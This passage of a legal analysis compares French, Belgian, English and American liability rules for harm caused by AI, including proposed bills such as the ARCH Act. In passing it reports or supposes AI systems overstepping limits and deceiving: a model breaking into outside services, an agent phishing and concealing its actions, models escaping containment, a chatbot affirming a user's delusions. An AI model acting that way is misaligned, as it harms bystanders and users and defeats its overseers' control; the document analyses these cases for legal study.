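A defect in an AI system does not by itself bar a claim against the deployer as custodian. A hospital robot or an automated warehouse is a tangible thing, and the business that runs it normally has its use, direction and control. An injured third party can sue that business without identifying the model inside. If the robot's manufacturer and the model's developer are also liable, each owes the victim the full amount.

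The 2026 fairground decision affects who pays after that. The rider had broken a leg in several places. The operator was liable under its contract and the cord's manufacturer was liable for the defect, both without fault. French courts had usually split the cost equally between two parties in that position. The appeal court in Bourges did so, but the Cour de cassation reversed that part of its ruling. A professional user who was not at fault in using a defective product can recover everything from the producer.

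Kahn notes that the court did not say whether it relied on the producer's greater blame or on its larger part in causing the accident. It is therefore open to dispute whether the ruling applies when the operator is liable as custodian rather than under a contract. If the courts extend it to custodians, a warehouse operator whose robot injured a visitor would compensate the visitor and then recover the full amount from the producer of the defective component. The developer of the model could end up paying even though the visitor could not have sued it as custodian.

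The warehouse would have to prove the defect, and any fault in how it used the robot could prevent it from recovering in full. Instructions may be important. The fairground operator had kept the cord somewhere hot, but the cord was meant for outdoor use in summer and the manufacturer had supplied no manual that warned about heat. A developer that says little about what its model cannot safely do would be in a similarly weak position against a business customer.

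### Belgium's narrower rule

Belgium inherited the same sentence from the Napoleonic code, but its courts held custodians liable only when the thing was defective. Book 6 of the new Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2025, keeps that requirement and makes the custodian strictly liable for the damage that the defect causes (Article 6.16). The drafters took the test for a defect, the safety that people are entitled to expect, from product liability. Belgian courts had previously asked whether the thing differed from a normal example of its kind, a test that would have been awkward to apply to a model with no obvious equivalent.

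A French victim struck by a moving object can rely on the presumption that it caused the harm, while a Belgian victim must always prove a defect. The gap is smaller for AI, because French courts would probably require proof of abnormality anyway. Lawyers generally read the Belgian article as covering only tangible things, so it covers a robot containing a defective model but probably not the model alone.

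Book 6 is more helpful on who must pay. The custodian is the person with independent power to direct and control the thing, and the law presumes that this is the owner unless the owner proves otherwise. Someone knocked down by a delivery robot in Brussels can therefore claim against its owner first, leaving the owner to prove that a software company was in control. If a small delivery firm owns the robot and a large developer owns the robot's model, the firm has to make that argument with far less information about the model than the developer has.

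## The case for calling frontier AI an abnormally dangerous activity

A victim could try to use the common-law rule on dangerous activities to hold a developer liable for training or releasing a model. The victim would not have to show who had custody of the copy that did the damage. English judges created this kind of liability in the 1860s and have since narrowed it so far that it would almost never cover software. American judges kept a broader version, and the case for strict liability for frontier AI relies on that version.

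### How English judges narrowed their own rule

In 1860 a Lancashire mill owner named Rylands had contractors build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts under the site but did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded a coal mine that Fletcher worked nearby. Rylands had not been careless himself, but Justice Blackburn held that anyone who brings something dangerous onto his land must "keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, agreed in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), and Lord Cairns added that the defendant's use of the land had to be "non-natural".

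On Blackburn's wording, a developer whose model broke out of a test environment would look much like the defendant in *Rylands*, but later decisions ruled out that comparison. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), an explosion inside a wartime munitions factory injured an inspector. The House of Lords rejected her claim because nothing had escaped from the factory's land, and it refused to turn *Rylands* into a general rule on dangerous activities.

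In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery seeped into the ground and spoiled a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The tannery was not liable because nobody there could have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), a leaking pipe that supplied a block of flats washed away an embankment and exposed a gas main, and the gas company spent about £94,000 making it safe. The Lords considered piping water to flats an ordinary use of land and confined the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* to exceptional dangers.

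The judges reasoned that *Rylands* belongs to the law of nuisance, which protects people's interests in land, so it does not cover personal injury. Negligence law had also expanded since 1868, and Parliament had passed statutes on particular hazards. Lord Goff argued in *Cambridge Water* that Parliament should decide which high-risk operations carry strict liability, because it can define them precisely. English law is therefore now close to German law. If a computer worm written by an AI model shut down a hospital's equipment and injured a patient, the patient could not rely on *Rylands*, however dangerous the model was.

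### The American tests

The American rule also descends from *Rylands*, as Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, notes. Courts usually take its wording from the Restatements, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977), a judge weighs six factors, which come out differently for blasting and for AI:

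| Factor | Blasting beside a Brooklyn garage | Releasing a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | Yes | Disputed, since nearly all requests end harmlessly |
| Likelihood that any harm will be great | Yes | Yes, if the model can help with major cyberattacks or weapons |
| Inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care | Yes | Probably, since well-tested safeguards still fail |
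| Extent to which the activity is not in common usage | Few people blast | Few firms train such models, but more than a billion people use AI |
| Inappropriateness of the activity to the place | Strong in a crowded city | Hardly applies to a service available everywhere |
| Extent to which the danger outweighs the value to the community | Tunnels are useful, but the danger is severe | The value is large, which counts against strict liability |

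A judge can find an activity abnormally dangerous without all six factors, but one alone is normally not enough. Henson reports that most courts start by asking whether reasonable care can make the activity safe. If it can, they apply negligence law without considering the other factors.

Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010) reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when all actors take reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's location and its value to the community no longer matter. This favours those who want strict liability for AI, because a developer could not defeat the claim by pointing to the diseases its model might help cure.

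Section 20 counts only the risk that remains when "all actors" take reasonable care, which weakens the case for calling frontier AI abnormally dangerous. Nobody taking reasonable care would ask a model for help with a bioweapon, so a literal reading of the section excludes the risk of deliberate misuse. It leaves only the risk that a model will do serious harm while its developer and users are all behaving properly.

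Under both Restatements, strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. It does not apply if a lorry carrying dynamite knocks down a pedestrian without exploding, because that is an ordinary road accident. Likewise, if a model were abnormally dangerous because it could attack power grids, its developer would not be strictly liable for bad tax advice the model gave.

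### The risk that remains after reasonable care

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes strict liability for advanced AI, together with punitive damages for risks too large to compensate. Applying section 20, Weil finds it clear that training and deploying frontier models is not common, because it takes so much computing power. The case then depends on the risk that remains despite reasonable care. Weil believes the evidence shows that the risk of catastrophic misuse or misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) may still be highly significant.

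Weil concedes that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation", and that courts mechanically applying existing law would probably not do it. He argues that they should extend the doctrine because the reasons behind it also apply to AI. If "all actors" is read literally, only the misalignment part of his argument fits section 20.

Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts ask too narrow a question. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects that in an AI case, a court would likewise check whether the developer had done the standard testing and fine-tuning, but not whether anyone should have released such a model in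 the current state of knowledge. If the developer had taken the standard precautions and they were not enough to prevent the harm, the victim would lose.

This describes how courts handle car accidents, but negligence law does not limit them to this approach. Under the Second Restatement's commentary, which Henson quotes, merely carrying on an activity may be negligent if its value does not justify its risk. A court could therefore find that releasing a model was negligent in itself. Weil predicts that courts will rarely do so, which is plausible because a judge would have to weigh the model's benefits across all its uses against a catastrophe that has never happened.

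That comparison is also hard to avoid under strict liability. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that liability works even when experts disagree about AI risk, because developers pay for the harm that actually occurs. This is true once strict liability applies, but under section 20 a judge must first decide whether the risk is highly significant, and the experts' disagreement matters to that decision. Weil explains in an interview, Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that this is a question of law, so the jury does not decide it.

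In the same interview, Weil imagines a system with a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths, so a judge could reasonably call the risk highly significant even though the catastrophe would probably never occur. A judge can estimate the risk of blasting from a long record of accidents. A developer facing Weil's claim would say that the one in 10,000 figure was a guess, and the victim's expert would have no such record to support it.

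Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites events at OpenAI in July 2026 as evidence. An OpenAI model had broken into at least four outside services, and the company took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for one of the breaches. According to Porcaro, developers themselves say that models are getting better at hacking and that guardrails are bound to be imperfect. On this account, advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, which is the usual reason for strict liability. Under his proposal, the hosting provider and the model's user would be jointly liable, and judges and juries would no longer have to decide from current research what reasonable care required.

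Porcaro calls the OpenAI case "a perfect example", but he also says the company tested the model with few safeguards. If better safeguards would have prevented the theft, a negligence claim might succeed, and the case is weak evidence of the risk that remains when a developer is careful. The doctrine has also traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, as Porcaro acknowledges, whereas the known stolen data consisted of answers to a test of hacking skill. He thinks courts might extend the doctrine, particularly when a cyberattack causes physical harm.

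### Danger that nobody can predict

Henson bases her case for strict liability on unpredictability, but she tests the six factors on a system much less capable than a frontier model, a predictive tool that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The tool ranked patients by expected cost. Black patients had historically spent less on health care, so it selected fewer of them than their illnesses warranted. Henson concludes that the tool arguably meets three of the six factors: the risk is high, the harm is serious, and reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. She accepts that it does not meet the other three, because it was widely used, suited to hospitals and valuable.

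Some of Henson's evidence on reasonable care supports the opposite conclusion. When researchers and the manufacturer changed what the tool predicted, they removed 84 per cent of the measured bias, so more careful design could have avoided most of the harm. Henson treats the other 16 per cent as unavoidable and estimates that it could affect almost four million Black patients a year. She calculated this as 16 per cent of all the Black patients such tools assess, which would be right only if the original bias had harmed every one of them.

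The existing test fits AI awkwardly, so Henson would revise it. She would drop the factors of common usage and place, and add whether an AI system's harms are unforeseeable even with reasonable care. Her best example is medical software that learned to identify patients' race from X-rays. Nobody had trained it to, and the researchers who studied it could not explain how it did.

Henson's new factor is in tension with section 20 of the Third Restatement, which requires the risk to be foreseeable. Henson herself accepts that there is no adequate reason for strict liability if a defendant neither knew nor should have known that its conduct was harmful. The conflict is limited, because people can foresee a general kind of harm without foreseeing the particular event. A tiger's keeper knows that tigers bite without knowing when this one will. Similarly, a frontier developer knows that its model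 may find an unexpected way around a restriction, even if it cannot predict which one. However, a danger that nobody had imagined, even in general terms, would satisfy Henson's factor but not section 20.

### Limiting the rule to the most dangerous systems

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes legislation that would declare AI abnormally dangerous only when it is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable, all three together. Those who create or operate such a system would be jointly and severally liable for any harm it did, without proof of fault. Executives and board members would also be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Aguirre hopes this liability would keep companies from building such systems until they could make them trustworthy.

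A developer could return to ordinary fault liability by qualifying for a safe harbour. Safe harbours would cover systems trained and run below a computing threshold, systems that were weak, narrow or passive, and systems that their developers could prove safe and controllable. A self-driving car, for example, could qualify because it is narrow, even though it is autonomous. A developer relying on the computing threshold would need only credible estimates of the computing used. For the other safe harbours, it would have to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system qualifies, and get an agency or accredited auditor to approve it.

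This design counts generality itself as part of the danger, so it avoids the problem that European lists of high-risk uses have with general-purpose models. Aguirre's scheme also moves the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to show beforehand that the model was not abnormally dangerous, instead of leaving a victim to persuade a judge that it was.

The safe harbours protect developers less than they appeared to in March 2025. Aguirre defines a weak system as one roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks, and a passive one as having very limited ability to carry out complex tasks without a person's direct involvement. Frontier models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so those sold as agents are neither weak nor passive, and by definition they are not narrow. Their developers would need to prove that the models are safe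 and controllable. Current methods for aligning and monitoring models are not good enough for that, so in practice the scheme would make the leading laboratories strictly liable.

### Suppliers and the people who use what they supply

Ramakrishnan stresses another obstacle under existing American law. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers and distributors of dangerous things strictly liable under this doctrine, as opposed to users. A shop that sells dynamite, for example, is normally not strictly liable for the harm a blaster causes with it, though the blaster is. In *Burkett v Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gunmaker, the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself" and not to come from improper use. The Third Restatement's commentary takes the same view of gun sales.

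*Indiana Harbor Belt v American Cyanamid* (1990) applied similar reasoning to a chemical shipper. American Cyanamid had sent a railway tank car of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, through the Chicago area. The car leaked in a rail yard, and the authorities evacuated nearly 3,000 people. The clean-up cost the yard's operator about $981,000, and the operator sued American Cyanamid. Judge Posner refused to apply strict liability because the leak had probably resulted from careless maintenance or inspection, which negligence law could deal with. He also wrote that abnormal danger is a property "not of substances, but of activities", and that the relevant activity was transporting the chemical, not making or shipping it.

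Russian lawyers still dispute this point, but on Posner's view an American victim must show that the developer did something dangerous, not merely that the model's weights are dangerous.

Advocates of strict liability reply that the activity is training and releasing the model, which only developers do. The strength of this reply depends on how the developer supplies the model. A developer that posts weights online resembles the dynamite shop, because somebody else runs the copy that does the damage. A developer that hosts the model is more like a blaster who takes orders from customers, because its own computers carry out every request and it can refuse any of them. A developer testing a model internally supplies it to nobody, so it cannot use the cases on sellers as a defence.

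Publishing a model would then be legally safer for its developer than keeping control of it, as under the Russian rule on holders. To avoid this, a court could treat the release itself as dangerous, but it would have to distinguish releasing a model from selling guns. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil suggests a possible distinction, which is that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are trying to build safeguards that separate good uses from bad ones. This distinction is weak for open-weight models because their safeguards are so easy to remove.

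Firms between the developer and the victim raise a similar problem. Filan asked Weil about a model that one company trains, another fine-tunes and a third sells. Weil answered that the court would have to decide which of these steps was abnormally dangerous, and negligence law would govern the rest. If all three steps were abnormally dangerous, the victim could collect the full damages from any of the three companies in most states.

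### Uncommon to make, common to use

Under the Second Restatement's commentary, an activity is in common usage if most people, or many people in the community, customarily carry it on. Using AI now plainly meets that definition, but training a frontier model does not, since only a handful of companies can afford it. Weil therefore treats the requirement that the activity not be in common usage as easy to meet.

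Showing that frontier AI is not in common usage is harder than he suggests. The Third Restatement's commentary treats electricity and gas supply as common usage even where a single company provides it, because wires and mains reach most homes and people are used to living with them. A hosted model that hundreds of millions of people use looks a lot like a utility. Ramakrishnan adds that more developers, including some outside the United States, will soon be able to build models with highly dangerous capabilities, which will make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

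Henson's answer draws on the commentary, which explains the condition by people's tendency to accept familiar risks and fear new ones. She argues that people cannot accept a risk they do not know about. In a survey she cites, only 30 per cent of Americans could identify all six examples of AI in everyday life. She also describes a patient with a broken leg whose insurer stopped paying for her nursing home after an algorithm predicted a 15-day stay, although her doctor had told her to keep off the leg for at least six weeks. The patient learned of the algorithm's role only through litigation.

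This answer is convincing for hidden algorithms but less so for chatbots, which people choose to use. Even so, somebody who asks a chatbot for recipes has hardly agreed to the risk that the same model could help attack a water system. A court could reasonably define the activity narrowly, separating answering everyday questions, which is common, from training a model beyond any earlier level of capability and testing it on systems connected to the internet, which is still rare. Under that definition, the common-law rule would best fit accidents during development.

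### The ARCH Act

Both obstacles come from judge-made law, and a legislature can declare an activity abnormally dangerous even if courts would not, as Ramakrishnan accepts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for American states that would make such a declaration. The institute is a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and Aguirre co-founded it. The institute published the bill in July 2026, and no state appears to have introduced it.

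The bill makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which can take any of these forms:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

The deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models. A developer whose chatbots caused 100 unconnected suicides in a year would therefore meet the threshold. A developer cannot defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

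Under these thresholds, similar cases can have very different outcomes. Suppose a model releases a worm that damages a million office computers without disrupting critical infrastructure. If repairs cost $900 each, the total is $900 million, and every owner has to prove negligence or a defect. If they cost $1,100 each, the total is $1.1 billion, and the developer is strictly liable for all of it. An owner's rights would depend on other people's losses, and she might not know the total for months. The July 2026 breaches at OpenAI, which prompted Porcaro's article, would almost certainly fall below every threshold.

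A frontier developer is a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act, and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The 10²⁶ threshold is in brackets so that states can change it. The model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing catastrophic harm. That last requirement would add little in a lawsuit, because a model that has caused a catastrophe was evidently capable of causing one.

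The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the computing threshold as applying to the model, but in the bill it applies to the developer. A small firm that uses little computing power to turn someone else's model into an effective hacking tool is therefore not a frontier developer, and the company that trained the original model may have to pay for what the small firm did.

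All frontier developers whose work contributed to the model's capabilities or to how it was deployed are jointly and severally liable. They can then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. A company that publishes weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any copy or modified version within five years of release. This solves the problem that downloaded copies pose under the Russian and French rules, because liability does not depend on who holds the copy or has custody of it.

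Developers face less liability for publishing a model's weights than for hosting it. The general provision covers all catastrophic harm, without the open-weight provision's foreseeability requirement or five-year limit. If courts read the open-weight provision as replacing the general one, a developer could reduce its liability by giving up control of the model. If they read it as an addition, the five-year limit would have no effect. The drafters should say which reading they intend and define "high-capability AI model", the term the open-weight provision uses in place of "frontier AI model".

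The bill exempts downstream deployers, resellers, cloud providers, toolmakers and users from its liability rules, provided they are not under common control with a developer in the chain. This comes close to channelled liability, but other law still applies to them, so a hospital that installed a model carelessly could still face a negligence claim. The bill also voids contracts that require anyone other than a frontier developer to cover a developer's liability. This ban is meant to prevent large developers from leaving the cost with their customers, as they can under the Vietnamese law.

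Read literally, the ban would also void liability insurance, because an insurer is a company other than a frontier developer that promises to cover the developer's losses. A court would probably avoid this result, since the institute says the ban targets contracts that push liability onto smaller businesses. But an insurer would want an express exception before selling a policy.

Another provision of the bill may reach further than the institute intends. According to the institute's summary, frontier development is ultrahazardous only when it causes catastrophic harm. But under the bill, developing, training and releasing frontier models is abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law" of the state, whether or not catastrophic harm results. The bill also preserves all other common-law claims. Someone who suffered a single serious injury could therefore argue that the legislature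 had already classified frontier development as abnormally dangerous, which Weil expects courts to hesitate to do, and that ordinary strict liability should apply.

### Other American bills

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, takes a narrower approach that does not depend on abnormal danger. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it sends phishing emails, steals strangers' identities and hides what it has done. As Weil explains in *The Case for AI Liability*, the victims would have to prove that the conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable without proof that it was careless. Since many torts depend on state of mind, a court would presume that the AI system had the same state of mind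 it would infer in a human, unless the developer rebutted the presumption.

An Illinois bill introduced in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), would instead limit developers' liability. A frontier developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for critical harm only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harm includes the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). These thresholds are close to those in the ARCH Act, but under SB3444 the developer gets more protection when harm reaches them. OpenAI supported the bill. On 22 May 2026 the state senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills.

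Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the federal AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, and Hawley compared them to a defective toy car that injures a child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

| Bill | Harm covered | What the victim must prove besides harm and causation |
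|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Catastrophic harm | That the total harm reaches a threshold |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | Harm from conduct that would be a tort if a human did it | That neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the conduct |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Critical harm | Intent or recklessness, if the developer has published its safety documents |
| AI LEAD Act | Harm from AI systems as products | Normally a defect |

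A person whose identity the phishing agent stole could sue under the Rhode Island bill, but could sue under the ARCH Act only if the same developer's models had also caused a catastrophe. If a criminal used a model to black out a city, the developer would be strictly liable under the ARCH Act but would not be liable under the Rhode Island bill, because the criminal intended the harm.

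## The case for fault and product defect instead

A victim who relies on a danger rule has to fit a general-purpose model into a category designed for cranes, boilers or blasting. Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence suits these models better because it can account for their benefits. He would change two parts of negligence law to help people who have clearly suffered wrongful harm from a model. The European Union relies mainly on product liability.

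### Misuse of harmless abilities

Ramakrishnan uses several examples to argue against a general rule of strict liability. In one, a model teaches programming to someone who later robs a digital wallet. In another, a model makes sending e-mail so efficient that a criminal can infect far more computers with malware. Under such a rule, both developers would have to pay because the crimes depended on their models. He thinks virtually all courts would reject that result, since the developers had only made teaching and e-mail better.

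American judges limit liability in similar cases even under negligence. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether a customer has a driving licence, although some unlicensed buyers will predictably hurt people. Such a "no-duty" ruling lets a judge end a case before a jury considers whether the defendant was careful. Strict liability gives judges no equivalent way to take account of an activity's social value.

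If a university carelessly fine-tunes a diagnostic model, Ramakrishnan would hold the university liable, and would hold the developer liable only if it had reason to expect such carelessness. Courts have treated makers of sound components similarly. In *O'Neil v Crane* (2012), the California Supreme Court doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the "unknowable risks" of every product its parts might be used with. A general-purpose model can go into far more products than the valves in that case could.

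These examples are strongest as objections to a rule that covers all harm from a model. Sukhanov's reading of Article 1079 comes close to such a rule for hosted models, since the holder pays for whatever harm the source causes. Weil and the Future of Life Institute propose narrower rules, and the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design excludes harm that the user intended. Under that bill, a developer would not be liable if someone used skills learned from its model to rob a digital wallet.

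### Benefits the developer is not paid for

Ramakrishnan also objects more generally that strict liability makes a developer bear all the costs of its activity when it receives only part of the benefits. Suppose a medical feature earns a developer $10 million a year and brings another $50 million in benefits to patients and hospitals that don't pay for it. The feature is carefully designed, but its mistakes still cause $20 million of harm a year. Society is $40 million better off, but a strictly liable developer would lose $10 million a year and withdraw the feature. Under negligence, the developer would keep it, and the injured patients would bear the $20 million.

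The objection applies to any useful activity, but Ramakrishnan thinks it is stronger for a general-purpose technology, which is especially likely to benefit people who don't pay for it. He gives the example of vaccines, where liability probably drove some manufacturers out of the market. According to research he cites, later legal protection from liability revived the market.

In *Powell v Fall* (1880), an English judge took the opposite view, reasoning that a dangerous machine harms the public and should go out of use if its profits cannot cover the damage it does. That reasoning would eliminate the medical feature in the example, but it would be right if the $50 million in outside benefits did not exist. Ramakrishnan does not estimate these benefits for AI, and developers have an interest in overstating them. A developer that charges for its model also receives some of the value its customers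 get.

### Subsidies and refusals

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts that activities can benefit outsiders but denies that this is a reason to prefer negligence. He would extend strict liability to common dangerous activities, such as hunting, construction and natural gas transmission. Where an activity benefits outsiders, he would combine strict liability with a subsidy. In the medical example, a $15 million subsidy would turn the developer's $10 million loss into a $5 million profit. The injured patients would receive compensation, and taxpayers would pay for a benefit the public enjoys.

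Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, makes the same argument about frontier AI. He favours grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of development that help outsiders, and notes that Congress already spends billions on such subsidies. He considers letting developers impose their risks on other people a poorly targeted subsidy. This is a fair criticism of negligence, which leaves the injured patients to bear the losses from something that benefits everyone else.

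Ramakrishnan replies that nobody could calculate the right subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He also argues that even a generous subsidy would leave developers with a reason to refuse particular requests. For example, most people who ask what dose of a common medicine is dangerous want to avoid an accident, but a few may intend to hurt themselves. If the developer must pay whenever an answer contributes to self-harm, and receives the same subsidy whether or not the model answers, it has a reason to train the model to refuse. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would remove that incentive, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would create one or that officials could run it well.

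He considers having the government reimburse developers after each case. But that would amount to a public compensation scheme, and it would make little sense to require injured people to sue a developer before they could collect from it.

His reply shows that a general subsidy would not fully solve the problem, though negligence would not either. Ramakrishnan accepts that legal costs and mistaken verdicts would also make developers too cautious under negligence, which is why he wants judges to dismiss weak claims early. Competition limits how cautious a developer can be, because customers get annoyed when a model refuses reasonable requests. The incentive to refuse is therefore strongest when an answer helps the user a great deal but earns the developer almost nothing.

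The objection about benefits is weak when a model does something nobody wanted. For example, no useful service depends on allowing an agent to empty a stranger's bank account while doing its user's bookkeeping. Ramakrishnan accepts that his objection would largely not apply to a narrow strict liability rule for clear malfunctions.

### Where a dangerous capability begins

Supporters of strict liability could limit it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, which would exempt the e-mail model. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could apply this limit consistently. He compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own with one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code and one that finds them only in simple code. The risk falls from one model to the next, but there is no obvious point where it stops being abnormal. A court would have to ask how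 much danger each capability adds and how good a reason the developer had for releasing it, which courts already ask openly in negligence cases.

Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability becomes less attractive when there is a good reason to release a dangerous capability. Once many models can attack computer networks, publishing another may help defenders find and repair weaknesses more than it helps attackers. He treats this as an open empirical question. Under negligence, a developer could offer evidence of this benefit, but under strict liability that evidence would not affect whether the developer had to pay.

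The difficulty of drawing a line is a weaker objection, because every legal category has borderline cases. A legislature can set a threshold, even a slightly arbitrary one, that developers can read before they release a model, whereas a jury decides what was reasonable only after the accident. The ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's model bill, also avoids most of the problem by basing strict liability on the size of the harm, so a court would count deaths or financial losses and would rarely need to classify a capability.

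### A malfunction rule for negligence

The evidence of what a developer failed to do is in its own files, and few experts can explain it to a jury. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent testers used to work for the leading developers and depend on them for access to models. He expects most victims of egregious failures to find enough evidence eventually, but the expense of finding it reduces what they can get in a settlement and may stop some from suing.

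Under his malfunction rule, a plaintiff who proved that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could go before a jury without further evidence of negligence. The jury could, but need not, infer negligence from the failure itself. In a stronger version, the plaintiff would win unless the developer proved that it had taken reasonable care. Both versions extend a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", which covers accidents that do not ordinarily happen without negligence. In either version, the plaintiff would still have to prove causation.

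Courts could define a malfunction in several ways. They could ask whether the conduct would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human had done it, as when an agent steals money. They could ask whether it violated a clear expectation of safety, as when a chatbot assures a psychotic user that his delusions are true. Or they could compare the model's behaviour with the developer's stated intentions for it. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis would probably not count as a malfunction, so the patient would need other evidence of carelessness.

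The stronger version would require the defendant to disprove fault, putting an American victim in roughly the position that a Russian victim already has under Article 1064. Like the Rhode Island bill, it could compare the model with a human wrongdoer, but it would let a careful developer escape liability.

The difference might not matter much in a case like OpenAI's. Its model broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, which would be a crime if a person had done it, so a jury could infer carelessness. OpenAI would then have to explain why it had tested the model with few safeguards. But if a developer had taken every reasonable precaution, the victim would win under strict liability and should lose under the malfunction rule. Ramakrishnan accepts that outcome partly because a developer that can avoid liability by being careful has more reason to guard against harm too large for it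 to pay for.

Making carelessness easier to prove might give plaintiffs less reason to investigate what companies did. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to burden an injured person for the sake of public information, and that plaintiffs will investigate anyway because evidence of serious misconduct can increase damages. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

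The malfunction rule would not remove the limits on negligence claims for purely financial loss, so Ramakrishnan's other change would create a duty to take care not to release models that commit fraud or similar wrongs. He relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank over an employee's fraud. The bank knew or should have known that the employee might defraud people. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is more closely connected to its model than the bank was to its employee, because the developer created both the model and its tendency to deceive. This is a sensible extension, but courts would have to develop it one kind of wrong at a time, and early victims could not be sure of recovering anything.

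### Product liability in court

American product liability applies only when someone has sold or otherwise distributed a product, so it does not cover a model that an insider steals, one that an enemy intercepts on its way to a government laboratory, or one that escapes during internal use. Negligence can cover all three. In *United States v Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court recognised that those who keep anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. This duty closely parallels that of a developer storing dangerous model weights.

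Ramakrishnan also worries that product liability directs jurors to the wrong questions. Under California's standard instruction on design, jurors consider whether a safer alternative design was feasible. That makes sense if the developer told its model to please users at all costs, but much less if employees ignored warnings about a suspicious customer, because the model might have had no design flaw.

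Product liability can also favour customers over bystanders. In *Gaines-Tabb v ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a manufacturer after someone made its fertiliser into a bomb, because the plaintiff could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. On that reasoning, a model that worked exactly as a hacker wanted would not be defective, even if the hacker used it to harm others.

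Despite these objections, Ramakrishnan remains open to product liability as a supplement to negligence. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued after her son, who had been using the company's chatbots, killed himself. A federal trial court in Florida treated the chatbot application as a product and refused to dismiss the case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, so no jury decided whether the application was defective.

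State courts disagree about whether other software is a product. A Missouri appeals court treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as one. A California trial court held that social media platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims against them to continue. This classification may matter less than it seems, because developers have mostly defended themselves by saying they were careful. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. In its response to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI describes its testing and calls its precautions reasonable.

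A Chinese court chose fault liability in a case with much lower stakes. A user had asked a chatbot about a university campus, and it gave false information and promised 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong. In a ruling publicised in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product. It held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company and rejected the claim because the company was not at fault.

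### Europe's rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It counts software as a product, so an AI developer is a manufacturer. Suppose a parent uses an app built on a general-purpose model to work out a child's dose of medicine, and a wrong answer puts the child in hospital. If the app was defective, its maker is liable no matter how careful the maker was.

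The model's developer may be liable too, because the directive treats software inside another product as a component. The child's family would have to show that the component was defective and that it made the app defective. Each company would then owe the full amount. A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. So if the app maker told the model to ignore the child's weight, the developer should not have to pay.

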